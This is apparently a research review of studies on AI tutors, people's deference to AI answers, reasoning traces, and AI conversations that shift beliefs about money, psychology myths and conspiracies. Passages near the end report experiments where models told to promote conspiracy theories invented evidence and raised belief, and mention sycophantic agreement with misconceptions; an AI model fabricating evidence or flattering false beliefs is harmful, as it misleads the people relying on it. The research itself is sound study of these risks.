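*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) measured learning over whole terms in a trial of 7,200 students. The researchers asked instructors to design AI tools for their own classes, most of which were in applied science and mathematics. They randomly chose which classes would get the tools immediately and which would wait a term, then compared how much each group's exam results had changed from earlier years. Students took the exams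 without AI.

Scores rose by 0.32 SD (95% CI 0.06 to 0.59) when the researchers analysed individual students and by 0.26 SD (95% CI 0.02 to 0.51) when they analysed class averages. The confidence intervals are wide, but the results are still impressive because they come from ordinary exams after a full term instead of questions at the end of a practice session.

But it isn't clear which tools produced the gains. Some instructors built Socratic coaches, while others built practice tutors, business simulations or guides to the course materials, and the average class had tools for three purposes. Most instructors required students to try a problem or explain their reasoning before getting an answer, which might be one reason for the gains. Li and colleagues say their trial was too small to compare the designs, so it is stronger evidence for using AI in a well-planned course than for Socratic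 tutoring.

### What does the learner need to know already?

Asher and colleagues expect questioning to help most when a problem is too hard for someone to solve alone but manageable in smaller pieces. If the problem is easy, a short explanation should be enough and would save time. If the person is so far behind that they can't answer even the smaller questions, they may need proper teaching first.

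Their results neither confirm nor rule this out. The benefit of Socratic tutoring didn't vary reliably with starting scores, but everyone who could solve the river problem had already left the study. The tutoring did reduce the effort and strain of the session more for people who started with lower scores. This is some evidence against the worry that questions overwhelm beginners, although these beginners were adults learning to write a short equation.

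An AI often has to work out what someone knows from a single message. The manager can calculate percentages and clearly knows that customers cancel, so the AI might reasonably ask how many customers the firm will have after a month. A manager who doesn't carry the total forward, like nearly half the students in the simplest store experiment, might answer "100" instead of 10,100. Repeating the question probably wouldn't help, because the manager would lack the idea it was meant to bring out. The AI would have to explain that the total carries forward, and could then ask the manager to work out the second month.

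## When do people accept an AI's answer instead of reasoning?

A tutor can hold back an answer until a learner has tried to work it out, but most chatbots give one as soon as someone asks. The manager could put the AI's figure of 11,200 in the plan without wondering where it came from. In several recent experiments, researchers measured how often people accept answers this way by giving them an AI that was deliberately set up to be wrong sometimes.

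### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 people. They adapted their puzzles from Shane Frederick's 2005 Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly and a right answer that takes a little thought.

In one of Frederick's original puzzles, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and takes 48 days to cover a lake. How long does it take to cover half the lake? The answer is 47 days, because the patch doubles from half the lake to the whole lake on the last day. The tempting answer of 24 days is an example of exponential growth bias. It would be right if the patch grew by the same amount each day, but on day 24 the patch still has 24 doublings to go, so it covers only 1/2²⁴ of the lake, or about one part in 17 million.

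In the first experiment, 121 people attempted seven puzzles alone, and 238 had a chatbot they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation.

| Condition | Puzzles solved correctly |
|---|---|
| No AI | 45.8% |
| AI set to be right | 71.0% |
| AI set to be wrong | 31.5% |

These averages include the nearly half of puzzles for which people never opened the chatbot. When people did open it, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people hand part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, but keep thinking about the problem themselves.

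Some of the people who followed wrong advice may not have given up their own judgment. The group without AI got more than half the puzzles wrong, so many people with the chatbot had probably already thought of the tempting answer before the chatbot confirmed it. But the AI must have misled others. People who opened the chatbot rejected only 20% of its wrong advice, so they solved at most 20% of the puzzles where it was wrong. They would have solved 46% of them alone if they had done as well as the group without AI.

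Access to the AI also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 on a scale of 0 to 100, although the AI was wrong about half the time. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

Shaw and Nave point out that surrender need not be irrational, because relying on a system that is usually better than you can be the best policy. In their results, people with access to an AI that was right half the time solved about 51% of the puzzles, slightly more than people without it. If they had behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would have solved about 67%. The participants also had no reason to suspect that someone had told the chatbot to make mistakes. It is more worrying that their confidence rose by 12 points when their accuracy had risen by only five.

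### Do people check more when mistakes cost them?

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, 238 of 450 people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned straight away whether each answer was right. The others got neither rewards nor feedback. Everyone also solved one puzzle without AI, as a baseline.

| Condition | No rewards or feedback | Rewards and feedback |
|---|---|---|
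| No AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| AI set to be right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| AI set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

People who received rewards and feedback rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% for people who received neither, and followed slightly more of the right advice. Shaw and Nave conclude that the combination reduced cognitive surrender. However, the group with rewards and feedback also did much better on the puzzle they solved alone. Compared with that baseline, they still scored about 19 points lower when the AI was wrong, while the other group scored 12 points lower. The baselines are rough because each comes from one puzzle, but people seem to have become better at the puzzles in general and no safer from bad advice.

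Shaw and Nave didn't test rewards and feedback separately, and the feedback may have caused most of the effect. It showed people that the chatbot made mistakes, something the manager might not discover until the end of the year.

People can also respond to a hard question by admitting that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to do this, in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, because the AI they used nearly always got these wrong. In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 3%. In another, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% and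 raised average confidence from 30 to 76.

Financial incentives slightly reduced how often people consulted the AI. When people gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, they consulted it on 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 without the incentive. In a later experiment that reminded people of the stakes before every question, those with AI declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%, but people without AI declined 41% of the time.

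These experiments provide little evidence about whether AI replaces thought, because nobody can work out the colour of a uniform by reasoning. They do show that people treat an available answer as a reason to stop doubting. A manager who would once have told a colleague "I'm not sure what happens to the base" may now confidently give a figure.

### What is left when the AI is taken away?

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested what people could do after using an AI for about ten minutes. Their three experiments involved 1,222 US adults. In the first, people practised twelve fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6, with or without an AI. The AI already had the solutions, so people could get one just by typing "answer?". It then disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. People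 could skip any problem.

| Experiment | Solved alone after practice with AI | Solved alone after practice without AI | Skipped after practice with AI | Skipped after practice without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with a test beforehand | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, but people with the AI could solve that many by copying its answers. They dropped 41 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so more people who struggled with fractions remained in the AI group. In the second experiment, they excluded people based on a short test given before the practice. The gap in problems solved shrank from 16 percentage points to 6, and the difference in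 skipping could have been due to chance.

The group without AI had spent the session doing the problems themselves, so the AI group may have missed out on practice without losing any ability they had at the start. People were paid the same however they answered, so they had little reason to try. Some may have skipped problems because they were annoyed that the AI had gone. Liu and colleagues tested people only right after the practice, so we don't know whether the effect lasts.

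At the end of the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had mainly asked for hints or clarification. Liu and colleagues warn that this difference isn't necessarily causal, since people chose how to use the AI. Someone who wants to finish quickly may both copy answers and give up easily later. The two groups had done about equally well on a test beforehand, but that test consisted of only three easy problems.

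People who had the AI but said they never used it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the group that had no AI. Both groups had practised without help, so the gap probably reflects differences between people who ignore an available answer and people in general. Similar differences could explain why people who asked for hints did better than people who took answers.

Bastani and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison by assigning students in Turkish high-school mathematics classes to different kinds of help. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better during practice than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam without it, as Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) report in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*. Other students used a version that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the solutions. They improved even more during practice, but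 did about as well on the exam as students who had never had AI. The hints therefore prevented the harm but didn't leave students knowing more.

### Why do some people learn more with AI?

Contractor and Reyes (2026) found in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* that an ordinary chatbot can help people learn. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They let only about half use AI. Everyone then took a test without AI, and another about a week later.

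Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 SD) higher on the first test and 3.9 points (0.21 SD) higher on the second. The essays they wrote without AI a week later were also 0.24 SD better.

Liu and colleagues gave people an AI that could do the exact exercise they were supposed to practise. Contractor and Reyes asked students to learn new material, and the students most often used ChatGPT to explain concepts. Students with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching. Everyone had the same time limit, so letting the AI do some of the writing left more time to study. Outside the study, a student might finish early instead.

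Contractor and Reyes also read the students' conversations with ChatGPT. Students who had worked with the AI kept an advantage a week later, while those who had let it write for them did not. The students chose how to use the AI, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The comparison is weak because only 9% of the users, probably about seven people, delegated the writing.

Workplace results differ just as much. Contractor and Reyes cite one experiment in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. In another, by Shen and Tamkin, programmers who used AI while learning unfamiliar tools did substantially worse on a test taken without it. The lawyers' results fit the idea that people need some existing knowledge to learn from an AI's work. Junior lawyers may lack the knowledge that lets senior lawyers see why a draft is good.

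Rismanchian and colleagues looked for effects of chatbots on students' ordinary work in ten years of records from ALEKS, a platform for learning mathematics. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require them to manipulate a graph on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' time on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31% among high school students and 9% among middle school students, with no detectable change among ten-year-olds. In separate placement tests, time on word problems also fell, but only when nobody was supervising the students.

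On supervised tests, students' odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If they had been getting 60% right, they would now get about 53% right. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 44%, and the researchers couldn't see who had used AI. But other explanations don't easily account for the whole pattern. For example, if word problems had become easier to do quickly, students should have sped up under supervision too.

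### Do explanations make people more careful?

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) report in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that in most earlier experiments, people who saw an AI's explanations accepted its wrong answers about as often as people who saw only the answers, or more often. Explanations should help people catch mistakes, because a wrong answer often needs a bad argument to support it. Researchers suggested that people instead treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence.

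Vasconcelos and colleagues think people roughly calculate whether checking is worth the effort. In simplified form, suppose someone believes that an AI is wrong with probability p, that accepting a wrong answer would cost them L, and that a check would cost them C and always find the mistake. Checking is worthwhile only if p × L is greater than C. A manager who thinks the AI has a 5% chance of being wrong, and that a bad forecast would cost the firm $10,000, should spend at most $500 worth of time checking.

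An explanation can make people more careful by reducing the effort it takes to check the AI's answer. In many earlier experiments, explanations hardly reduced that effort. When the task was to answer questions about a passage, for example, reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage, so people who wanted to save effort accepted the answer without checking it.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the correct exit from a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw its route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so people could find the mistake by following the line by eye.

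The highlighted route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, though the researchers had expected it to help in medium ones. In the largest mazes, where finding the exit without help was hard, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the suggested exit. In the other experiments, explanations helped more when they were easier to check. A line through the maze, for example, was easier to check than a written list of directions ("left, up, right, up"). People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more for being right.

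By this reasoning, "400 people join and 300 leave, so you gain 100 a month" is a good explanation for the manager, who already has both figures and can check it in seconds. A page about customer retention might be just as accurate, but a busy manager would probably skip to the number at the end.

Mistakes in the mazes are unusually easy to spot, though, because anyone can see a line crossing a wall. People with a flawed mental model may not recognise a mistake. If an AI wrongly told the manager that a 20% fall in sign-ups means a 20% smaller base, the manager would find the explanation easy to check and would still accept it.

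### Making people think first

Designers can also force people to think. In an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), which Vasconcelos and colleagues discuss, some people had to wait before they saw an AI's explanation. Measures like this reduced overreliance, but they also made people reject more of the AI's correct advice. People did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

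That is a problem for anyone who sells an AI, since users can switch to one that answers at once. Better decisions in the moment also may not lead to better understanding. In Trattner's study, people who judged health claims before seeing the AI's verdict showed no clear benefit a week later.

### Does it help to see the AI's reasoning?

Many AI systems now produce a long series of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Some show users the full trace and others show a summary. Researchers have found that a trace can differ from the process that actually produced the answer, even though it may look like a record of that process.

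In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten logic problems from the US law school admission test and an AI that answered five of them correctly. People who saw only the AI's answers solved 6.2 problems on average, and people who also saw summaries of its reasoning solved 6.1. But the summaries raised people's trust in the AI from 3.6 to 3.8 on a five-point scale.

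People who saw full traces solved only 5.5 problems. The traces may not be why, because this group also used a different AI model and had to press a button to see its final answer. All three groups thought they had solved about eight problems, and people who thought they had done well scored hardly any better than the rest.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people to judge an AI's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong. The participants had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve such problems. Each of five groups of 25 people saw something different alongside the answers.

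| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

The last column shows how well people told right answers from wrong ones. People who saw traces did as well on this as people who saw arguments on both sides, and they accepted no more wrong answers than people who saw only the answer. These figures don't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only arguments on both sides truly help people tell the difference.

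Presenting both sides may be worth trying, since the group shown both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers. But each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, so a gap of seven points could easily be due to chance.

Palod and colleagues also asked people whether each explanation had helped them see how the AI reached its answer. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged it correctly 56% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer only 36% of the time and judged it correctly 67% of the time. Confusing reasoning seems to have made people suspicious, often with good reason, while reasoning that read well made them less wary.

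People may also check reasoning less carefully when it supports the conclusion they want. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who agreed with a model's answer tended to trust it more and notice fewer errors in its displayed reasoning. This is only a correlation, and people who missed an error would be more likely to agree. But it suggests the manager would check an AI's reasoning least carefully when the AI had made the same mistake as the manager.

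*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should stop asking AI systems to give reasons for their answers. It claims that phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make a system look like a careful thinker, which makes people more willing to let it think for them. The paper doesn't test this claim, but Fernandes and colleagues' finding that summaries raise trust without raising scores gives it some support.

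The argument applies best when users treat an explanation as evidence that the AI is reliable. The manager can instead check the explanation against the facts. For that purpose, "400 join and 300 leave" needs to describe what happens to the customers, even if it doesn't describe what happened inside the AI. Banning such explanations would leave the manager with only a number, and the manager would have to start again to check it.

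### Which conditions predict deference?

The best evidence suggests that people accept an AI's answer instead of reasoning when that answer is easily available. When researchers randomly assigned access to an AI, access alone changed how many questions people answered and how sure they felt. When Marcoccia and colleagues displayed the AI's advice automatically, without waiting for people to ask, the share of questions that people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%. A spreadsheet that shows an AI's forecast beside the sign-up figures could therefore lead the manager to accept the forecast without reasoning first.

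Evidence that time pressure makes people defer to an AI is mixed. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, people with 30 seconds per puzzle opened the chatbot slightly less often than people with no limit, and they followed 72% of its wrong advice, compared with 75% for the other group. But when Shaw and Nave combined their experiments, people under time pressure were less likely to reject wrong advice and find the right answer. Time pressure may do more to stop people from working out another answer than to make them believe the AI.

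Trust in AI strongly predicts deference to it. In the first experiment, the odds of following wrong advice were about 3.5 times as high for each additional standard deviation of trust. But people rated their trust after the puzzles, so those who had caught the chatbot making mistakes may have trusted it less. In the combined results, people who enjoy effortful thinking and those who did well on a short reasoning test were more likely to reject wrong advice and solve the puzzle themselves.

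Deference should therefore be most likely when someone trusts the AI, has little to lose from a mistake and would find it hard to check the answer. Most people in these experiments had no answer of their own to defend, or only a passing hunch. They gave up hunches easily, following 93% of the AI's right answers in Shaw and Nave's first experiment even though each contradicted the tempting answer. The manager, by contrast, has written out an argument and may already have shown it to colleagues. This could matter a great deal, because the AI has to change an existing belief as well as supply an answer.

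## When an AI talks someone out of a false belief, do they understand why it was false?

Conversations with an AI can weaken people's beliefs on subjects from investing to conspiracy theories. Most researchers who have shown this asked people to rate their own belief, and those ratings can change just because people trust the AI. Some of the experiments still offer clues about whether people understood, because the researchers varied the AI's arguments or how trustworthy it seemed, and a few tested what people could do afterwards.

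### Correcting beliefs about investing

*Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026) reports three preregistered studies of US adults with full-time jobs. Participants rated their agreement with ten common misconceptions about money, from −100 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). One was that trading shares costs nothing if the broker charges no commission. In fact, a buyer still usually pays slightly more for a share than a seller receives. At the end, participants re-rated the statement they had agreed with most.

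In the second study, 721 people each did one of four things in between. Some talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had instructions to persuade them of the opposite view. Others talked to the same model, but its instructions were to stay neutral and help them reflect. The rest either wrote their own reasons for the belief or, as a baseline, defined some financial terms.

| Activity | Change in belief compared with the baseline | Became at least 5 points surer of the misconception |
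|---|---|---|
| Defining financial terms (baseline) | – | 10.8% |
| Writing out their own reasons | +1 | 19.6% |
| Talking to a neutral AI | +2 | 27.6% |
| Talking to an AI that argued against the belief | −49 | 8.3% |

Beliefs started at an average of 56, so a 49-point fall is very large. Talking to the neutral AI did no better than defining financial terms, and it left more than a quarter of people more confident in their false belief.

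Some people in the neutral group became surer, but the group's average hardly moved, so others probably became less sure. GPT-4o's responses may explain this. When Ross and colleagues asked it to rate the statements several times, it agreed on average with some of the misconceptions, and its ratings of a single statement could vary from agreement to disagreement. Some people may therefore have talked to an AI that agreed with their misconception. A manager who asked an AI to "talk through" the forecast, without asking whether it was right, could end up more convinced of the 20% argument.

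The 49-point figure is probably a little too high. Ross and colleagues dropped people who sent the persuading AI fewer than three relevant messages, but had no such rule for the other groups. They kept 76% of the people who talked to the persuading AI and at least 95% of everyone else. By a rough calculation, the effect would still be about 37 points if none of the people they dropped had changed their minds.

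### Signs that people took the AI's word for it

Several of Ross and colleagues' results suggest that people accepted the correction at least partly on trust, although the researchers didn't ask anyone to explain why a statement was wrong or to apply the correction to a new investment.

On average, people ended up undecided. In the third study, for example, people who heard arguments suited to their knowledge of finance lowered their ratings by an average of 54 points, from about 54 to about zero. Ross and colleagues take this movement towards zero as a sign that the AI corrected people without overwhelming them. But the statements are false, and someone who understands why commission-free trading still costs money should disagree that it's free. Someone who has heard from a credible source that they are wrong, but can't see why, would probably give a rating near zero. The average would also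 be zero if half the people ended at −50 and half at 50, even though nobody would be undecided.

People also changed their minds more when they thought highly of the AI. In the first study, 239 people discussed a financial misconception with one chatbot and a matter of opinion, such as whether cats are better pets than dogs, with another. Their belief in the misconception fell by about 30 points more than their belief in the opinion. It fell furthest among those who found the financial chatbot more convincing, likeable and competent than the other one. People who knew less about finance changed their minds more, and their higher opinion of the chatbot accounted for about a third of that difference.

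This is weaker evidence of deference than it looks, because people rated the chatbot after talking to it, and anyone who had just changed their mind would call it convincing. They might have found it credible because its arguments made sense to them.

The third study, by Ross and colleagues, gives a stronger hint that people can accept an argument without following it. It divided knowledge of finance into seven levels and had the AI speak at a person's own level, well above it or well below it. At the lowest level, the AI gave advice like "don't put all your eggs in one basket". At the highest, it could mention "Fama-French five-factor loadings", a term from academic research on share prices. Beliefs fell by 54 points with matched language, by 67 with language that was too advanced and by only 26 with language that was too simple. The difference between 54 and 67 could be due to chance, but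 the jargon should have worked much worse than matched language if people had needed to follow an argument to accept it.

People thought the AI was less competent and less useful when its language was too simple. If an AI began by explaining percentages, the manager might lose respect for it before it reached the point about cancellations.

The groups weren't fully comparable, however. In the two mismatched groups, the AI's language had to be at least three levels away from the person's own, so nobody with high knowledge could hear arguments far above their level, and nobody with low knowledge could hear arguments far below it. In the first study, people with below-average knowledge had moved about 23 points further than those with above-average knowledge, so some of the gap between 67 and 26 may come from who was in each group. Ross and colleagues also kept only 44% of the people who heard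 matched language, compared with 71% and 80% in the other two groups.

### How much depends on who seems to be speaking?

A better way to measure the role of trust is to change how trustworthy the AI seems while keeping its instructions the same. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, did this with 2,144 Americans who held an economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before a short conversation with ChatGPT, some participants read that its training data favoured sources close to the party they opposed.

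Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, with the strongest warning. Among people who had agreed strongly at first, 34% completely reversed their view without a warning, compared with 22% with the strongest warning.

Some of the correction therefore depended on trust, and that share may be larger than 28%, because many people probably still trusted ChatGPT to some extent after reading the warning. The warning also made people write more and argue more with the AI. People who argue may examine the evidence more closely, or they may only look for reasons to reject it. DiGiuseppe and Robison think the second is more likely.

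*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 955 people talked to the same chatbot, described as either an AI or an expert. The chatbot weakened conspiracy beliefs and other poorly supported beliefs equally well under both descriptions.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, got a different result with conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Confidence in the theory fell by about 13 points out of 100 among people who thought they were talking to a human and by 7 among people who knew it was an AI. The supposed human was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, so greater expertise probably doesn't explain the larger drop. People did see the human as more neutral. But Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted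 they were talking to a human, and those people may also have been harder to persuade.

If people had judged only the arguments, the label would have made no difference in either experiment. Ballot and colleagues suggest that the label mattered in their experiment because health is more personal, or because people had become warier of AI. Neither experiment supports the idea that people change their minds just because an AI is speaking, but they could still be trusting whoever seems calm and well informed.

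### Does a conversation work better than a textbook?

*AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (Corbett and Tangen, 2025) compared conversation with reading as ways to correct misconceptions. The 375 participants each held at least one misconception about psychology, such as that we use only 10% of our brains. One group had a three-round conversation with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about the misconception they believed most strongly, and another read a textbook-style passage about theirs. A control group chatted with the AI about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs.

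The table shows average belief on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true) among people who answered every survey.

| Group | Before | Straight after | 10 days later | 2 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI conversation about the misconception | 91 | 52 | 50 | 57 |
| Textbook passage | 93 | 62 | 64 | 66 |
| AI conversation about something else | 89 | 85 | 78 | 75 |

The AI conversation beat the textbook at first and after ten days. After two months the difference was no longer statistically significant, and Corbett and Tangen conclude that the two groups had converged, but the evidence for that is thin. Adjusted for people's starting beliefs, the AI's lead was 9.8 points at first, 12.2 at ten days and 8.1 at two months. The 95% confidence interval for the two-month lead runs from about 1 point in the textbook's favour to 17 in the AI's, so the lead may have shrunk a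 little, disappeared or stayed the same.

Part of the long-term fall in belief would have happened without any correction. Corbett and Tangen had picked each person's highest rating, and an unusually high rating tends to be lower the next time. Belief fell by 14 points over two months in the control group, compared with 34 points in the group that discussed the misconception.

The AI may also have had an unfair advantage over the textbook. Corbett and Tangen call their passages refutations but wrote them to address the misconceptions only indirectly, while the AI challenged each person's belief openly. The AI's early lead of 9.8 points is about 0.3 SD, roughly the benefit of adding a refutation to an ordinary text. A passage that named the mistake might have done as well as the conversation.

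*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports that, after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, a conversation with an AI reduced conspiracy beliefs by 0.38 SD compared with a control group. But some of the controls had read a fact sheet and others had only chatted about something irrelevant, so that figure doesn't show how much the conversation added to the effect of the facts alone.

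Corbett and Tangen's participants resembled Ross and colleagues' investors. Immediately after the conversation, their average belief was close to 50, halfway between "definitely false" and "definitely true". Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the topic at 76 out of 100, compared with 63 for people who had read the textbook. The control group rated theirs at 80 for topics such as cats and dogs. Chatting may make people feel well informed about any topic, although it is also easier to feel confident about pets than about the brain.

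Corbett and Tangen consider whether the AI changed people's minds because its corrections were easy to take in or because people weighed the evidence. People tend to believe statements that they can process easily, but the effect can wear off. Belief ratings can't show which explanation is right. Asking people why brain scans contradict the 10% myth would have been more informative.

### Facts can move people in either direction

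The best evidence that people weigh what an AI tells them comes from work on conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo argued with 2,190 people about a conspiracy theory they believed, using evidence that addressed their particular reasons. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. Ross and colleagues, Corbett and Tangen, and Weijers and colleagues all drew on this experiment.

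The same three researchers then tested eight variations of the conversation with 1,297 people. *Just the facts* (2025) reports that the AI still reduced belief when people knew it was trying to change their minds, and when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade them. It had no effect when it tried to persuade people without giving evidence against the theory. People who felt persuaded mostly said the AI's evidence and reasoning had convinced them.

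This counts against the simplest kind of deference, in which people change their minds just because an AI disagrees with them. The AI needed evidence to persuade them, but they may have accepted that evidence on trust, as later experiments suggest many people do.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans were asked to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against the theory. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, belief fell by 12.1 points out of 100 when the AI argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when it argued in favour. People thought the AI promoting the theory gave stronger arguments and more new information than the AI arguing against it.

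One participant in a later experiment began 49% sure that the government was spreading "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, the participant was 99% sure. A second conversation corrected the false claims and explained that the trails are ordinary condensation, and the participant's confidence dropped to 10%. The final rating alone doesn't show that the participant understood why the belief was false, because invented evidence had also changed their confidence sharply minutes earlier.

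The participant may have followed the reasoning each time, since the invented evidence would have been a reason to worry if it had been real. But the participant had no way to check the evidence during the conversation, and so could understand only how it led to the conclusion. The manager can check the 400 sign-ups and 300 cancellations, but would have to trust the AI much more if it relied on industry statistics the manager had never seen.

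True facts can mislead people too, as in the manager's original argument, which drew a false conclusion from a true figure. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, the share of false claims in its arguments for conspiracy theories fell from 23% to 6%. Belief in the theories still rose by 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 without that instruction. In the first two experiments, belief rose by about 11 points in the most accurate quarter of conversations promoting conspiracies. The AI could select suggestive facts and leave out context that would have explained them innocently.

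Truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. Telling the AI to be accurate weakened its arguments for conspiracies far more than its arguments against them. Some people may have changed their minds completely because the true account made more sense, but someone who fully trusted the AI could have moved just as far.

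In the fourth experiment, whether people were misled depended heavily on which AI they talked to. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored its instructions to promote conspiracies, and belief fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly followed them, and belief rose by 16 to 23 points. Across all four experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their minds more readily in both directions. One would expect this from deference, whereas better understanding should make people easier to correct and harder to mislead.

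### Does an AI have to try to change someone's mind?

Ross and colleagues conclude that an AI must intend to correct a misconception, because their neutral AI had no benefit. *Just the facts* seems to contradict them, since facts alone were enough. But Ross and colleagues changed two things at once. They gave the persuading AI a statement of the opposite view and reasons collected from finance professors. The neutral AI got no such reasons and was told not to push people in any particular direction.

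Putting the two sets of results together suggests that the evidence mattered more than the intention.

| AI's aim | With evidence against the belief | Without such evidence in its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| To change the person's mind | Belief fell in both sets of experiments | No effect on conspiracy beliefs |
| To inform or discuss | Belief in conspiracies fell | No average effect on financial misconceptions |

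The neutral AI was free to mention counterevidence and may sometimes have done so. But GPT-4o didn't reliably recognise the financial misconceptions as wrong, so it couldn't be relied on to object to them. It may have known much more about famous conspiracy theories. If so, an instruction to persuade would matter mainly because it ensures that the AI brings up the evidence.

That explanation is uncertain because the topics differed and Ross and colleagues say that only their persuading AI held a multi-turn conversation. They could test the explanation by giving an AI the professors' reasons and asking it to present them without trying to change anyone's mind. If the explanation is right, beliefs should fall about as far as they did with the persuading AI.

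Simply telling the manager that 400 people join and 300 leave might therefore work as well as a determined attempt at persuasion. A neutral discussion that never mentioned the 300 departures could leave the manager's 20% argument intact, or even strengthen it if the AI sycophantically agreed.

### What can people do after the AI has gone?

People can change their beliefs a lot without getting better at judging the next claim. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. Participants judged whether news headlines and their pictures were real or AI-generated, discussed them with GPT-4o and judged them again. They then judged new ones alone. The researchers had tested the AI beforehand and removed the items it got wrong.

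The conversations helped people judge the headlines they discussed. People who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations, and average accuracy rose by 21 percentage points. But people's accuracy before they talked to the AI was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. That drop could be due to chance, but accuracy should have risen if people had also been learning how to spot fakes.

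Participants' accuracy on new headlines straight after the conversations fell by 15.3 points between week 0 and week 4, almost entirely because they missed more fakes. Rani and colleagues suggest that people had come to depend on the AI. But the study had no comparison group without AI, and each person judged only four new headlines at the end of a session. Tiredness, boredom or harder headlines in the last session could also have caused the drop, so the study is better evidence that people failed to learn than that the AI made them worse.

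How the AI talked to people may have mattered. People the AI asked more guiding questions tended to be better at spotting fakes before each session's conversations, and people who were given the answer at the start tended to be worse. However, Rani and colleagues looked at many such correlations, and an AI may ask more questions of people who are already doing well.

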